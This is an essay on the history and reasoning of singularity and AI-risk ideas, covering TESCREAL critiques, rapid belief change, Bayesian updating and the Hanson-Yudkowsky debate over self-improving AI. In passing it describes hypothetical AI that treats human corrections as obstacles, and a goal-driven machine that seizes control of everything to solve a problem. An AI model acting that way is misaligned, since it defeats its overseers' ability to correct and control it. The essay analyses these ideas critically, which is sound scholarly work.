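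Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who blogged about technology and democracy, criticised what he called "superlative" talk about the future. In 2007 a reader who signed as "Utilitarian" posted a reply that listed what he took to be Carrico's views and answered them one by one. According to the list, Carrico thought that enthusiasts neglected politics when they discussed nanotechnology, gave too little weight to the scepticism of mainstream scientists, and promised things that were almost certainly impossible, such as literal immortality. Utilitarian agreed with most of this.

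He disagreed with the charge that Singularitarians were religious cultists who believed in an end of the world, superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. He granted that some of the basic motives were similar, but argued that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same reasons, and only the antibiotics work. Somebody therefore has to examine the claims themselves.

Another commenter replied that people inside a cult can't do this impartially. He recalled that in 2004 a subscriber to SL4, Yudkowsky's email list, had blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. Nobody on the list, he said, had seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that a lone amateur had almost no chance of succeeding, but he didn't think there was a single guru, because the best-known figures criticised one another's ideas. The 1998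 debate supports his point about gurus, since Hanson, More and Bostrom all rejected central parts of Yudkowsky's position. The debate is weaker evidence about SL4, which attracted people who were already interested in Yudkowsky's ideas.

The same commenter thought that talk of existential risk encouraged fanaticism. He quoted Bertrand Russell's rule that when a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Russell's example was the burning of heretics. Utilitarian objected that the rule would also forbid most political action, because one person's chance of changing a policy is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. A rule against nearly all actions that are unlikely to succeed is indeed too strict. But a narrower rule, against doing serious and certain harm for an uncertain benefit, avoids this problem and still forbids burning heretics.

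### Does a religious form make a prediction false?

Critics still compare predictions about AI with religion. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a dream, found in books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others, in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the body. Such predictions do resemble religion, but that doesn't show that they are false. Nuclear weapons were real, for example, and Hughes noted that the threat of annihilation strengthened both religious and secular apocalyptic beliefs in the 1950s.

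The singularity's resemblance to a religious or political story weakens any argument from its popularity. If a story is appealing enough to win a thousand followers whether or not it is true, those followers are not evidence for it. The resemblance does not affect the strength of an argument about how a program might improve its own code.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the philosopher Toby Ord's warnings about AI with other predictions of disaster, and finds them closer to those of some evangelicals than to those of climate scientists. But the essay also argues that AI poses a very real risk for reasons unrelated to religion. For example, widespread use of AI might make climate change harder to address.

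The philosopher Karl Popper offered a more useful test by distinguishing technological predictions, which tell people what will happen if they build or do something, from prophecies about where history is going whatever people do. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between the two, because human ingenuity would produce it but human reason could not predict what came after it. Vinge's wall across the future is close to a prophecy. Yudkowsky's claim that a machine with a fixed final goal would treat corrections as obstacles is a technological prediction, because engineers can test it on small systems or avoid that design.

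### The politics of the posthuman future

Historians of political thought have asked who is supposed to bring the future about. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, borrowed her title from Yudkowsky's web page. She studied plans for cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, using mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. She found three ideas of a posthuman future. In the Promethean future, individuals use technology to remake themselves and accept no limits on their liberty. The spontaneous future relies on markets to organise knowledge scattered among many people. The scalar future comes from adding up individual interests rationally over the long term.

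More's surge, in which even a superintelligence has to trade and cooperate, is closest to the spontaneous future, and Bostrom's concern with everything humanity might become to the scalar one. Taillandier sees all three as attempts to think about unprecedented change in the terms of postwar liberalism. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* also covers the later concern with existential risk, where the aim is to preserve intelligence and civilization.

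Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, begin earlier, in Britain after the First World War. They concentrated on six thinkers, using published writings, UNESCO's digitised documents, the papers of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary and the archive of the Extropians list. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism and transform the human body. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a liberal internationalist. Esfandiary expected computer networks to make governments obsolete, and Max More rejected state sovereignty. Bostrom favoured global governance of technology by both states and markets.

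Bell and Taillandier argue that transhumanists' politics differ too much for transhumanism to be a single ideology. They call it a "constellation" that reworks older political traditions. But they find that most transhumanists think re-engineering human biology will do more for people than better institutions, give scientific or economic elites a leading role, and want humanity to expand into space. A democrat could object to all of this and still find Good's argument about self-improving machines convincing.

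The views of six prominent thinkers are also limited evidence of what ordinary members believed. Hughes surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and found that those on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one. But the association had begun partly as an alternative to the libertarian extropians, so its members were probably further left than other transhumanists.

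### Descent from eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader accusation in a 2024 paper. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future.

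*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, sets out Gebru and Torres's central claim that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. AGI means a machine that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability remain widespread among the people building it. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they drew on writings by leading figures, investigative journalism about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

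In a conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres traced modern transhumanism back to eugenics. The first eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations by influencing who had children. Some of them then asked why people should stop at the best possible human, and imagined a superior species beyond humanity. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other technologies offered a way to alter people directly, and by the early 1990s modern transhumanism had combined this method with the older goal of creating a superior species. Gebru said she was surprised by how direct the link was. She gave the example of Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name in 2007 and who, she said, wanted to build it to create posthumans.

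The early part of this history is well supported. Hughes presents Haldane as rejecting the pseudoscience and authoritarianism of eugenics, but Bell and Taillandier give a less flattering account. Haldane attacked eugenicists who used biology to justify class and racial inequality, but he also wanted to prevent the "inefficient one per cent" of the population from being born.

Whether transhumanism is still eugenics depends partly on the definition. Torres calls it "liberal eugenics" because its supporters say they would leave the choice to individuals, but suspects that in practice it would restrict their freedom. Hughes answers that almost all transhumanists defend reproductive freedom and regard selective breeding as a foolish distraction from gene therapies that could be available to everyone.

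The idea of a singularity has a different origin. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), also a hostile account, traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence from von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, to Good, and then to Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil. In this account, the last three turned it into an "eschatological vision", a story about humanity's final destiny. Good's argument requires machines that can design better machines, but no view about which people should have children. Eugenics may help explain why some people wanted a posthuman future, but it has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

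Grba is less reliable on the arguments themselves. He argues against Bostrom that a program with a predefined goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's examples don't require this. His calculator-building machine takes control of everything only as a means to solve a mathematical problem.

### Influence on the builders of AI

Gebru and Torres wrote in their paper that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI, though not everyone taking part subscribes to them. Torres had gone further in 2023, writing in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that little of what was happening in AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework." The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* credits a single text, Vinge's 1993 essay, with similar influence. It describes people building a future around the essay while "warring cults"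 argue about it.

To show that these ideas had this much influence, critics would have to show that companies would have acted differently without them. Goertzel's role is good evidence that a transhumanist helped define AGI as a goal, but much weaker evidence that these ideas explain what companies do, since companies also expect to make a great deal of money from AGI. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

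The science journalist Adam Becker makes a somewhat different argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks technology billionaires use visions of superintelligence, immortality and space colonies to present the growth of their businesses as a moral duty. This could be true even of a billionaire who learned of the extropians only when their ideas became useful.

### Shared members and shared beliefs

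Torres used Bostrom as an example to explain why the acronym was necessary. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Gebru and Torres found it impractical to repeat such a list for every person they discussed.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article for a magazine connected with effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders because it draws attention to assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. These include the beliefs that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But people who share premises can reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Brennan compares them to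 Republicans and Democrats, who would seem similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in choosing leaders by voting.

Torres agrees that there are two camps, but says they want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That is a large difference, because two people who want the same future can still disagree about whether anyone should build AGI if one puts the chance at 1 percent and the other at 90 percent.

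The early debates are a fair test of this objection because the participants read the same books and wrote to the same mailing list. Max More, den Otter and Eliezer Yudkowsky still disagreed about how fast the change would come and whether human survival mattered most. Someone who knew only that they were extropians could have guessed that they took superintelligence seriously, but not whether they wanted to hurry towards it.

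The charge of prejudice raises a similar problem. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures, and Torres points out that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. This evidence is damaging to the people concerned, but critics would need a survey or some other systematic sample to show that such attitudes are widespread.

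Some of those accused of belonging to TESCREAL don't recognise it as a group. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist in his life, though "apparently I'm great friends with them." Hughes, who had called the Singularitarians a sect, later joined Eli Sennesh in describing TESCREAL as a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets.

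Torres also calls TESCREAL a new secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world makes a community religious, "I'm all for religion." Brennan thinks the real dispute is over the factual question of whether AI might cause human extinction within thirty years, because people's answers determine whether they worry more about AI or climate change.

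That is true only if the estimated risk is fairly high. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which is enough reason to act even without counting anyone not yet born. At one chance in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and the case for putting AI ahead of malaria or climate change would depend heavily on the trillions of future people whom longtermists count. Torres objects to giving those possible people so much weight. Brennan answers that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around odds that small, because people who worry about AI generally expect it soon.

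## Should one argument change a person's beliefs at once?

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the LessWrong history of AI risk under the name lukeprog, reorganised his life after reading one paragraph. He had grown up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a popular blog about atheism. Around mid-2010 he found LessWrong, where he read Good's paragraph arguing for an intelligence explosion. He first described this in 2011, and again in *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the paragraph "ran me over like a train" because it followed directly from things he already believed, though he hadn't noticed.

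Muehlhauser spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept advancing. He had already read the moral psychologist Joshua Greene and David Hume, who argued that reason alone does not give anyone a goal, so he also concluded that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values. He set aside his other projects and spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He then won a visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. The institute hired him and soon made him its executive director.

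Muehlhauser's friend Will Newsome joked that Muehlhauser had two copies of the "Take Ideas Seriously" gene. Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) had recommended this kind of response as a technique. It pictured a person's beliefs as a web, where taking an idea seriously means revising one belief and then accurately and completely updating every belief connected to it, which is called belief propagation. Newsome thought most people compartmentalize instead, holding a belief without letting it affect the others, as some statisticians do when they play the lottery. His example of someone who did take an idea seriously was Yudkowsky, who on first reading about the singularity did not think "that's pretty neat!" and go off to study string theory.

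Yudkowsky is an awkward example to follow, because he changed his plans at once and later counted the next six years as a mistake. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be ethical. Muehlhauser had read Hume first, and he drew the opposite conclusion from much the same argument. He also changed his plans quickly, so speed doesn't explain why he did better than Yudkowsky.

Newsome wanted people to change their beliefs quickly, but also to work out why an idea might be wrong as well as why it might be right. He warned that some ideas were bad for mental health. He later added a notice that he no longer endorsed the post.

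### Learning what one already believed

One reader asked Muehlhauser what evidence could justify devoting his life to a possibility because of a single paragraph. Good's paragraph consists of a definition and some reasoning, with no data. Another reader replied that the paragraph had shown Muehlhauser that his beliefs were inconsistent, rather than giving him evidence. The reader added that an honest person who notices an inconsistency can't go back to ignoring it.

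The exchange touches on a gap in the standard theory of evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a probability for a claim, called a prior, and raises it when they observe something more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The theory assumes that this person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, so they could learn nothing from argument alone.

Philosophers know a version of this difficulty as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory *T* after evidence *E* as

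P(*T* | *E*) = P(*E* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*E*).

If everyone is already certain of the evidence *E*, then P(*E*) and P(*E* | *T*) both equal 1, and the probability of the theory *T* doesn't change. A common answer is that physicists did learn in 1915 that the theory implied the old fact.

Muehlhauser was in a similar position. He learned how beliefs he already held were connected, so it could be reasonable for him to change his mind quickly without any new facts. However, a person who discovers such a connection can respond in more than one way. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of each of two premises and 5 percent sure of a conclusion, and then sees that the premises together imply the conclusion. By their own estimates, the probability that both premises are true is at least 80 percent, so the conclusion must be at least that likely. They can raise their confidence in the conclusion to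 80 percent, or keep it at 5 percent and lower their confidence in one premise to 15 percent.

A reader of Good's argument can either accept its conclusion, an intelligence explosion, or question one of its premises. The right choice depends on how carefully they had thought about each belief. The argument assumes that each generation of machines improves on the last by enough to keep the process going, and few people have a settled opinion about that before they read Good. If they realize only while reading that they had taken this premise for granted, they have as much reason to question it as to accept the explosion.

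Another of Muehlhauser's readers warned that making beliefs consistent can make them less accurate. General relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other, but physicists keep both because each makes very good predictions in its own domain. They would know less if they gave one up for consistency.

### Watertight compartments

A commenter on Newsome's post defended compartmentalization by comparing the mind to a warship, whose builders divide the hull so that one leak can't sink it. He had read *Darwin's Black Box*, in which a biochemist argues that gradual evolution could not have produced the machinery of living cells. The commenter thought he could refute every argument in the book with five minutes' thought. He believed the biochemist had let his belief in God affect his science, and would have avoided a gross professional error by keeping the two apart. He argued that everyone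 holds at least one bad idea that would do damage if they took it seriously, and he considered the singularity a good example.

Someone answered that dividing a ship into compartments is a bad policy if small holes are common and nobody repairs a hole that floods only one compartment. The same person pointed out that the biochemist had let his faith change his beliefs about biology, but not the reverse. This is a good reply, because Newsome's method would have required influence in both directions. But it assumes that people can weigh two conflicting beliefs fairly, which may be hardest when they care deeply about one of them.

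Compartmentalizing a belief can also protect people who never give it up. A man may be sure that he will go to heaven when he dies and still take penicillin for pneumonia. If he applied that belief to all his decisions, he might not bother.

Phil Goetz (2009) argued in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* that whole communities develop this kind of protection. People who grow up in a religion learn which of its rules they can ignore, but converts sometimes try to follow them all. As a child, Goetz heard missionaries describe new converts who insisted on following Old Testament commandments and refused to let women teach them. He thought every culture contains dangerous ideas and illogical blind spots that stop people from acting on them. Someone who reasons well enough to lose a blind spot, but not well enough to reject the dangerous idea it guarded against, may behave worse than before.

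One reader objected that converts choose their religion, so they are probably more zealous than average to begin with. If so, Goetz's examples don't show that a lack of immunity makes people zealous. Muehlhauser imagined a critic making a similar point about him, that he had lost a cosmic mission along with his faith and found another in the singularity. He accepted that his psychology was some evidence about how far to trust him, although he did not recall ever feeling that Christ's return was imminent.

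Goetz suggested treating repulsion at a conclusion as a warning. This might have made the young Yudkowsky hesitate when he was prepared, on one view of ethics, to see people ground up for atoms. But as Goetz recognised, blind spots also protect bad customs. Americans declared that all people were equal while keeping slaves, and those who ended slavery had to take the declaration more seriously than their neighbours did.

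The Zizians, an extremist offshoot of the rationalist community linked to eight deaths, followed a theory of decision-making under which they should always escalate against threats, including threats from the law. Many effective altruists try to guard against such outcomes by keeping a few rules, such as a ban on murder, that no argument can override. Such a rule limits the damage without requiring people to compartmentalize their beliefs, since they can follow an argument to any conclusion and still refuse to kill for it.

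### How much is a convincing argument worth?

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a different reason for caution. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposes a new history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, as did several more rounds of argument. The cycle ended only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

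Alexander called this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, and he defended it on Bayesian grounds. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then his being convinced by an argument is no evidence that the argument is correct, and he should keep his prior belief.

The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases. Suppose someone gives a prediction a 5 percent chance before hearing the case for it, and they find arguments compelling 90 percent of the time for true predictions and 30 percent of the time for false ones. Out of 1,000 such predictions, 50 are true, and 45 of those come with a compelling argument. The other 950 are false, and 285 of those also come with one. So 45 out of 330 predictions with compelling arguments are true, or about 14 percent. The person should become almost three times as confident and still think the prediction is probably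 false.

The result depends heavily on how often false arguments fool them:

| How often an argument for a false prediction sounds compelling | Belief after hearing a compelling argument |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% |

A mathematician checking a short proof may be near the top of this table, and Alexander reading about the Bronze Age was at the bottom. A reader of Good is hard to place, because people learn how easily they are fooled by finding out later which arguments were wrong, and nobody in the 1990s could yet do this for predictions about superintelligence.

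Muehlhauser's week of looking for counterarguments should count as some evidence for the argument. If a true argument survives such a search 80 percent of the time and a false one 40 percent, surviving it doubles the odds that the argument is true, raising the probability from 14 percent to 24. The search would be stronger evidence if an expert did it, and almost no evidence if the searcher would not recognise the flaw on seeing it. A reader was right to ask Muehlhauser what he had found, because his account does not describe the counterarguments or explain why they failed.

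Alexander trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, and he was glad that some people never learn to distrust theirs, because only they can discover that something basic and supposedly unquestionable is wrong. He thought people should learn to take ideas seriously last, after learning all the skills for telling which ideas are correct.

His solution also requires experts who have studied the question. Professors of archaeology had spent their careers on the ancient Near East, but hardly anyone in the 1990s studied superintelligence for a living. Someone who wanted to defer to specialists could have found a few AI researchers who took the prediction seriously, such as Moravec and Minsky, but would not have found a consensus.

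### Judging by past cases

One way to set the prior in these calculations is to take the outside view, which judges a prediction by the record of similar predictions and ignores the reasoning behind it. Psychologists have good evidence that this works for everyday plans. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had usually finished similar work, they said one day before the deadline.

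Two people who took the outside view of the singularity reached opposite conclusions. A LessWrong user called taw put the singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and wrote that such beliefs had a consistent success rate of zero. Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he described history as a series of abrupt transitions between economic eras and argued that another might come soon.

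Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this "reference class tennis". He wrote that he could also compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. He thought that the outside view works for homework because each new essay resembles hundreds of earlier ones.

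Hanson had much less data. As Yudkowsky summarised it, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. Since about 1730 the economy's doubling time had fallen from 58 years to 15. Hanson extended this series to forecast an economy that doubles within weeks. Yudkowsky found the argument interesting but thought these changes were too different from one another to settle what a self-improving program would do. He objected most to the suggestion that people should rely on this argument alone because reasoning further about the program itself would make their estimates worse.

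Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw the difference between inside and outside views as a matter of degree. He objected that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" without showing that people who reasoned with them had been right before. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to stop a debate, but thought Hanson had done so in a 2008 post.

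One way to combine the two approaches is to use the record of past cases as the prior and the argument as evidence. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1 / (*n* + 2). If taw's class contains 50 failed prophecies, the prior is about 2 percent, and an argument that triples the odds raises it to nearly 6. With 1,000 failed prophecies, the prior is about 0.1 percent, and the same argument raises it to 0.3. On this approach, a record of nothing but failures justifies a low prior but never a probability of zero.

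Whether the members of a reference class are relevantly similar matters more than how many there are. Most prophets of a new world relied on scripture or revelation, so their failures are weak evidence about a prediction based on machines designing machines. Failed predictions that came with a plausible mechanism would be a better comparison, but there are fewer of them, and people would disagree about which to include.

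### Acting on a prediction that is probably false

Someone who ends up thinking the prediction is 14 percent likely may still have good reason to change what they do. If acting costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* only if the prediction is true, acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* is greater than *C* / *B*. With a benefit ten times the cost, the threshold is 10 percent, so an argument that moves someone from 5 percent to 14 percent changes the right decision, even though they still think the prediction is probably false. With a benefit a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1 percent, so they should already have acted at 5 percent.

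People who change careers after reading one paragraph may have become more confident that machines will outthink people, or they may have noticed for the first time how much would depend on it. Noticing the stakes takes much less evidence, which complicates the reader's question to Muehlhauser about evidence.

The calculation must also include the chance that one person's work makes a difference. Suppose there is a 14 percent chance of a machine that would kill eight billion people, and a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. The researcher would then save 1,120 lives on average. At 5 percent the figure would be 400, still far more than most people save in a career, so the decision depends very little on whether the argument was any good.

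Critics of this reasoning compare it to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment named after Pascal's argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. However unlikely his victim thinks this is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. A method that lets anyone take all your money this way must be flawed. Alexander had never heard a coherent answer to the argument, but had also never met anyone who fully accepted it and lived by it.

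One of Muehlhauser's readers promised that if anyone refused to pay such a mugger, he would produce twice as much good as the mugger had threatened harm. Nobody has reason to believe either the threat or the promise more than the other, so the two cancel out. Another reader placed work on AI risk in a grey area between an ordinary calculation and a mugging.

A 14 percent chance of disaster seems nothing like a mugger's magical threat, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. A single researcher's one-in-a-million chance of making a difference looks more suspicious, but a thousand such researchers might together have a chance of one in a thousand, much as millions of voters decide an election that no single voter is likely to swing. The harder problem is that nobody measured the one-in-a-million figure. The work might also bring the disaster closer, as Yudkowsky came to think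 his own early project could have done.

People can reduce this problem by starting with small steps that teach them something. Muehlhauser called his response "immediate and transforming", but he searched for a week, read for a month and wrote articles before he took a job. Someone who is 14 percent confident may be at 3 percent or 50 percent after a month of reading, and only then has to decide whether to move to another city.

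### Worrying in advance

Some people accept an argument but hardly change until they see what it predicted. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this failure in himself. He laughed when he first heard about the danger from AI in 2013. Later the arguments persuaded him, but the danger still felt unreal, and for years he thought this feeling might be a sign that something was wrong with the arguments. Then he tried the new language models of the early 2020s and became more worried. He had expected AI to improve about that much, so his gut feeling had not reflected information he already had.

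Carlsmith's remedy was to ask how worried he would be later and to worry that much now. A Bayesian's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. In his example, someone gives an 80 percent chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if not, at 10. Their estimate today should be

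(0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 10) = 42 percent.

But the model is still far away, so they may imagine that they would be only 20 percent worried if it turned out to be scary, and arrive at 18 percent overall. Anyone who can foresee the higher figure should use it now.

Carlsmith had made this mistake in a report two years earlier. He had given a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that people would build the dangerous kind of AI by then. These figures imply that if such AI were built, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8 percent. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

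People should not always adopt a fear they expect to feel later. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith trusted his future self about AI because his future self would have seen much more of it.

The averaging rule also limits how far people should expect their beliefs to move. They should see at most a 50 percent chance that the probability they give a claim will ever double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will grow tenfold. A person who gives an AI catastrophe one chance in a thousand should therefore be at least 90 percent sure that they will never raise that to one in a hundred.

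Within these limits, a belief can still move in a predictable direction. Carlsmith imagined a boat on a river with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate of the risk will rise to 10 percent, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches.

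In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader applied the limits to people whose estimates swing back and forth, as Carlsmith said his own did. An estimate of 20 percent should rise to 30 at most two times in three, and an estimate of 30 should fall back to 20 at most seven times in eight. Ten of these round trips in a row should therefore have a probability of at most about half a percent. People who expect to swing like this every week are probably responding to mood, or to whichever considerations they last thought about. Another reader asked who had done anything differently after changing their estimate, and whether it had helped.

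These limits imply that sudden conversions should be rare. If Muehlhauser had given an intelligence explosion a 1 percent chance before he read Good and 50 percent afterwards, at most one in fifty beliefs that start at 1 percent should ever rise that far. But the rule applies to people who have already worked out what their beliefs imply, and by his own account he hadn't. Carlsmith allowed for this too. He thought that someone who discovers that their old estimate was badly wrong should say "oops" and move straight to the better one.

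## How fast could self-improvement go?

Three responses to the predicted singularity depended on how quickly each generation of machines could improve on the last: Yudkowsky's early hurry, More's confidence that institutions would have years to adapt, and the later fear that nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

### Three cases

Hanson's 1998 scenario, in which an engineer keeps making itself 1 percent smarter, works as a simple model of any self-improving designer. Suppose each step makes the designer 1 percent faster and the first step takes time *T*.

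If every step requires the same amount of work, all of them together take

*T* + *T*/1.01 + *T*/1.01² + … = 101*T*.

The designer's speed therefore passes every limit before 101*T* has passed. If the work needed for each step also rises by 1 percent a step, it cancels the gain in speed, so every step takes *T* and speed grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 steps. If the work rises by 2 percent a step, speed grows roughly linearly over time.

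With a first step of one month, the designer reaches various speeds after about these times:

| Speed compared with the start | Equal work | Work rises 1% a step | Work rises 2% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.2 years | 5.8 years | 8.3 years |
| 10 times | 7.6 years | 19 years | 74 years |
| 1,000 times | 8.4 years | 58 years | 7,900 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.4 years | 116 years | 7.3 million years |

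The outcomes differ greatly, but someone watching the early steps would struggle to tell which case they were in. After four years, the designer is 1.9 times as fast if the work stays the same, 1.6 times if it rises by 1 percent, and 1.5 times if it rises by 2 percent. After eight years, the figures are 20, 2.6 and 2.

The equal-work case is the oldest. Yudkowsky assumed it in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter traced the argument to a 1985 paper by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Hutter pointed out that if computers did the research, Moore's law would in a sense imply its own breakdown, because progress would accelerate enormously rather than slow down as people usually expect.

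Kurzweil's simplest model, in which knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, is the 1 percent case. Hanson argued in 1998 that the work gets harder as the easy improvements run out. He gave no rate, but the steady rise in IQ scores that he cited resembles the 2 percent case. Good and Vinge never said how the difficulty of each step would change, so their arguments fit any of the three cases.

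The model also measures only speed. Hutter separated a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion by imagining a society of minds running inside computers. If the minds and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice nothing unusual. People outside see the activity accelerate, but they soon can't follow it, and eventually it may look to them like random noise. Computing power could therefore explode without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an intelligence explosion.

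### One machine or a whole economy

In November and December 2008, ten years after the debate on Vinge's essay, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement again on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

By this time both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected much faster growth than the world had ever seen. Hanson thought past trends made it reasonable to watch for a transition over several years to an economy growing hundreds of times faster. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI could pass everyone else within weeks or hours.

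Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company seeking investors. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make its toolmakers ever more productive, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought tools often improve one another this way, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out. By his count, only three in human history had greatly changed the growth of the world economy.

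The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computing tools. Engelbart's team built a working system of linked documents, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and shared text. The team had the right idea decades early, the skill to carry it out and a plan to use each tool to make the next, but came nowhere near taking over the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped them much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

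Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing. Better software helped Engelbart's team work but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would be better at making the next improvement. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Engelbart's case is good evidence that a feedback loop can exist and still be weak, so Yudkowsky needed a reason to think the AI's loop would be strong.

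The two also disagreed about whether an AI's improvements would stay inside it. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and others that hold it back, such as shared standards and leaks of information. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival. By contrast, the benefits of farming and industry spread more widely, which Hanson thought was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. He expected AI developers to buy, copy and adapt one another's work in the same way.

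Yudkowsky replied that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs with the same code each see an apple and build ideas around it, they already think in different private languages, and AIs with different designs would have even less in common. He pointed out that in 2008 a programmer starting a new AI project could buy data but hardly ever bought what another program had learned. This is no longer true, because programmers now routinely build on a large model that somebody else has trained.

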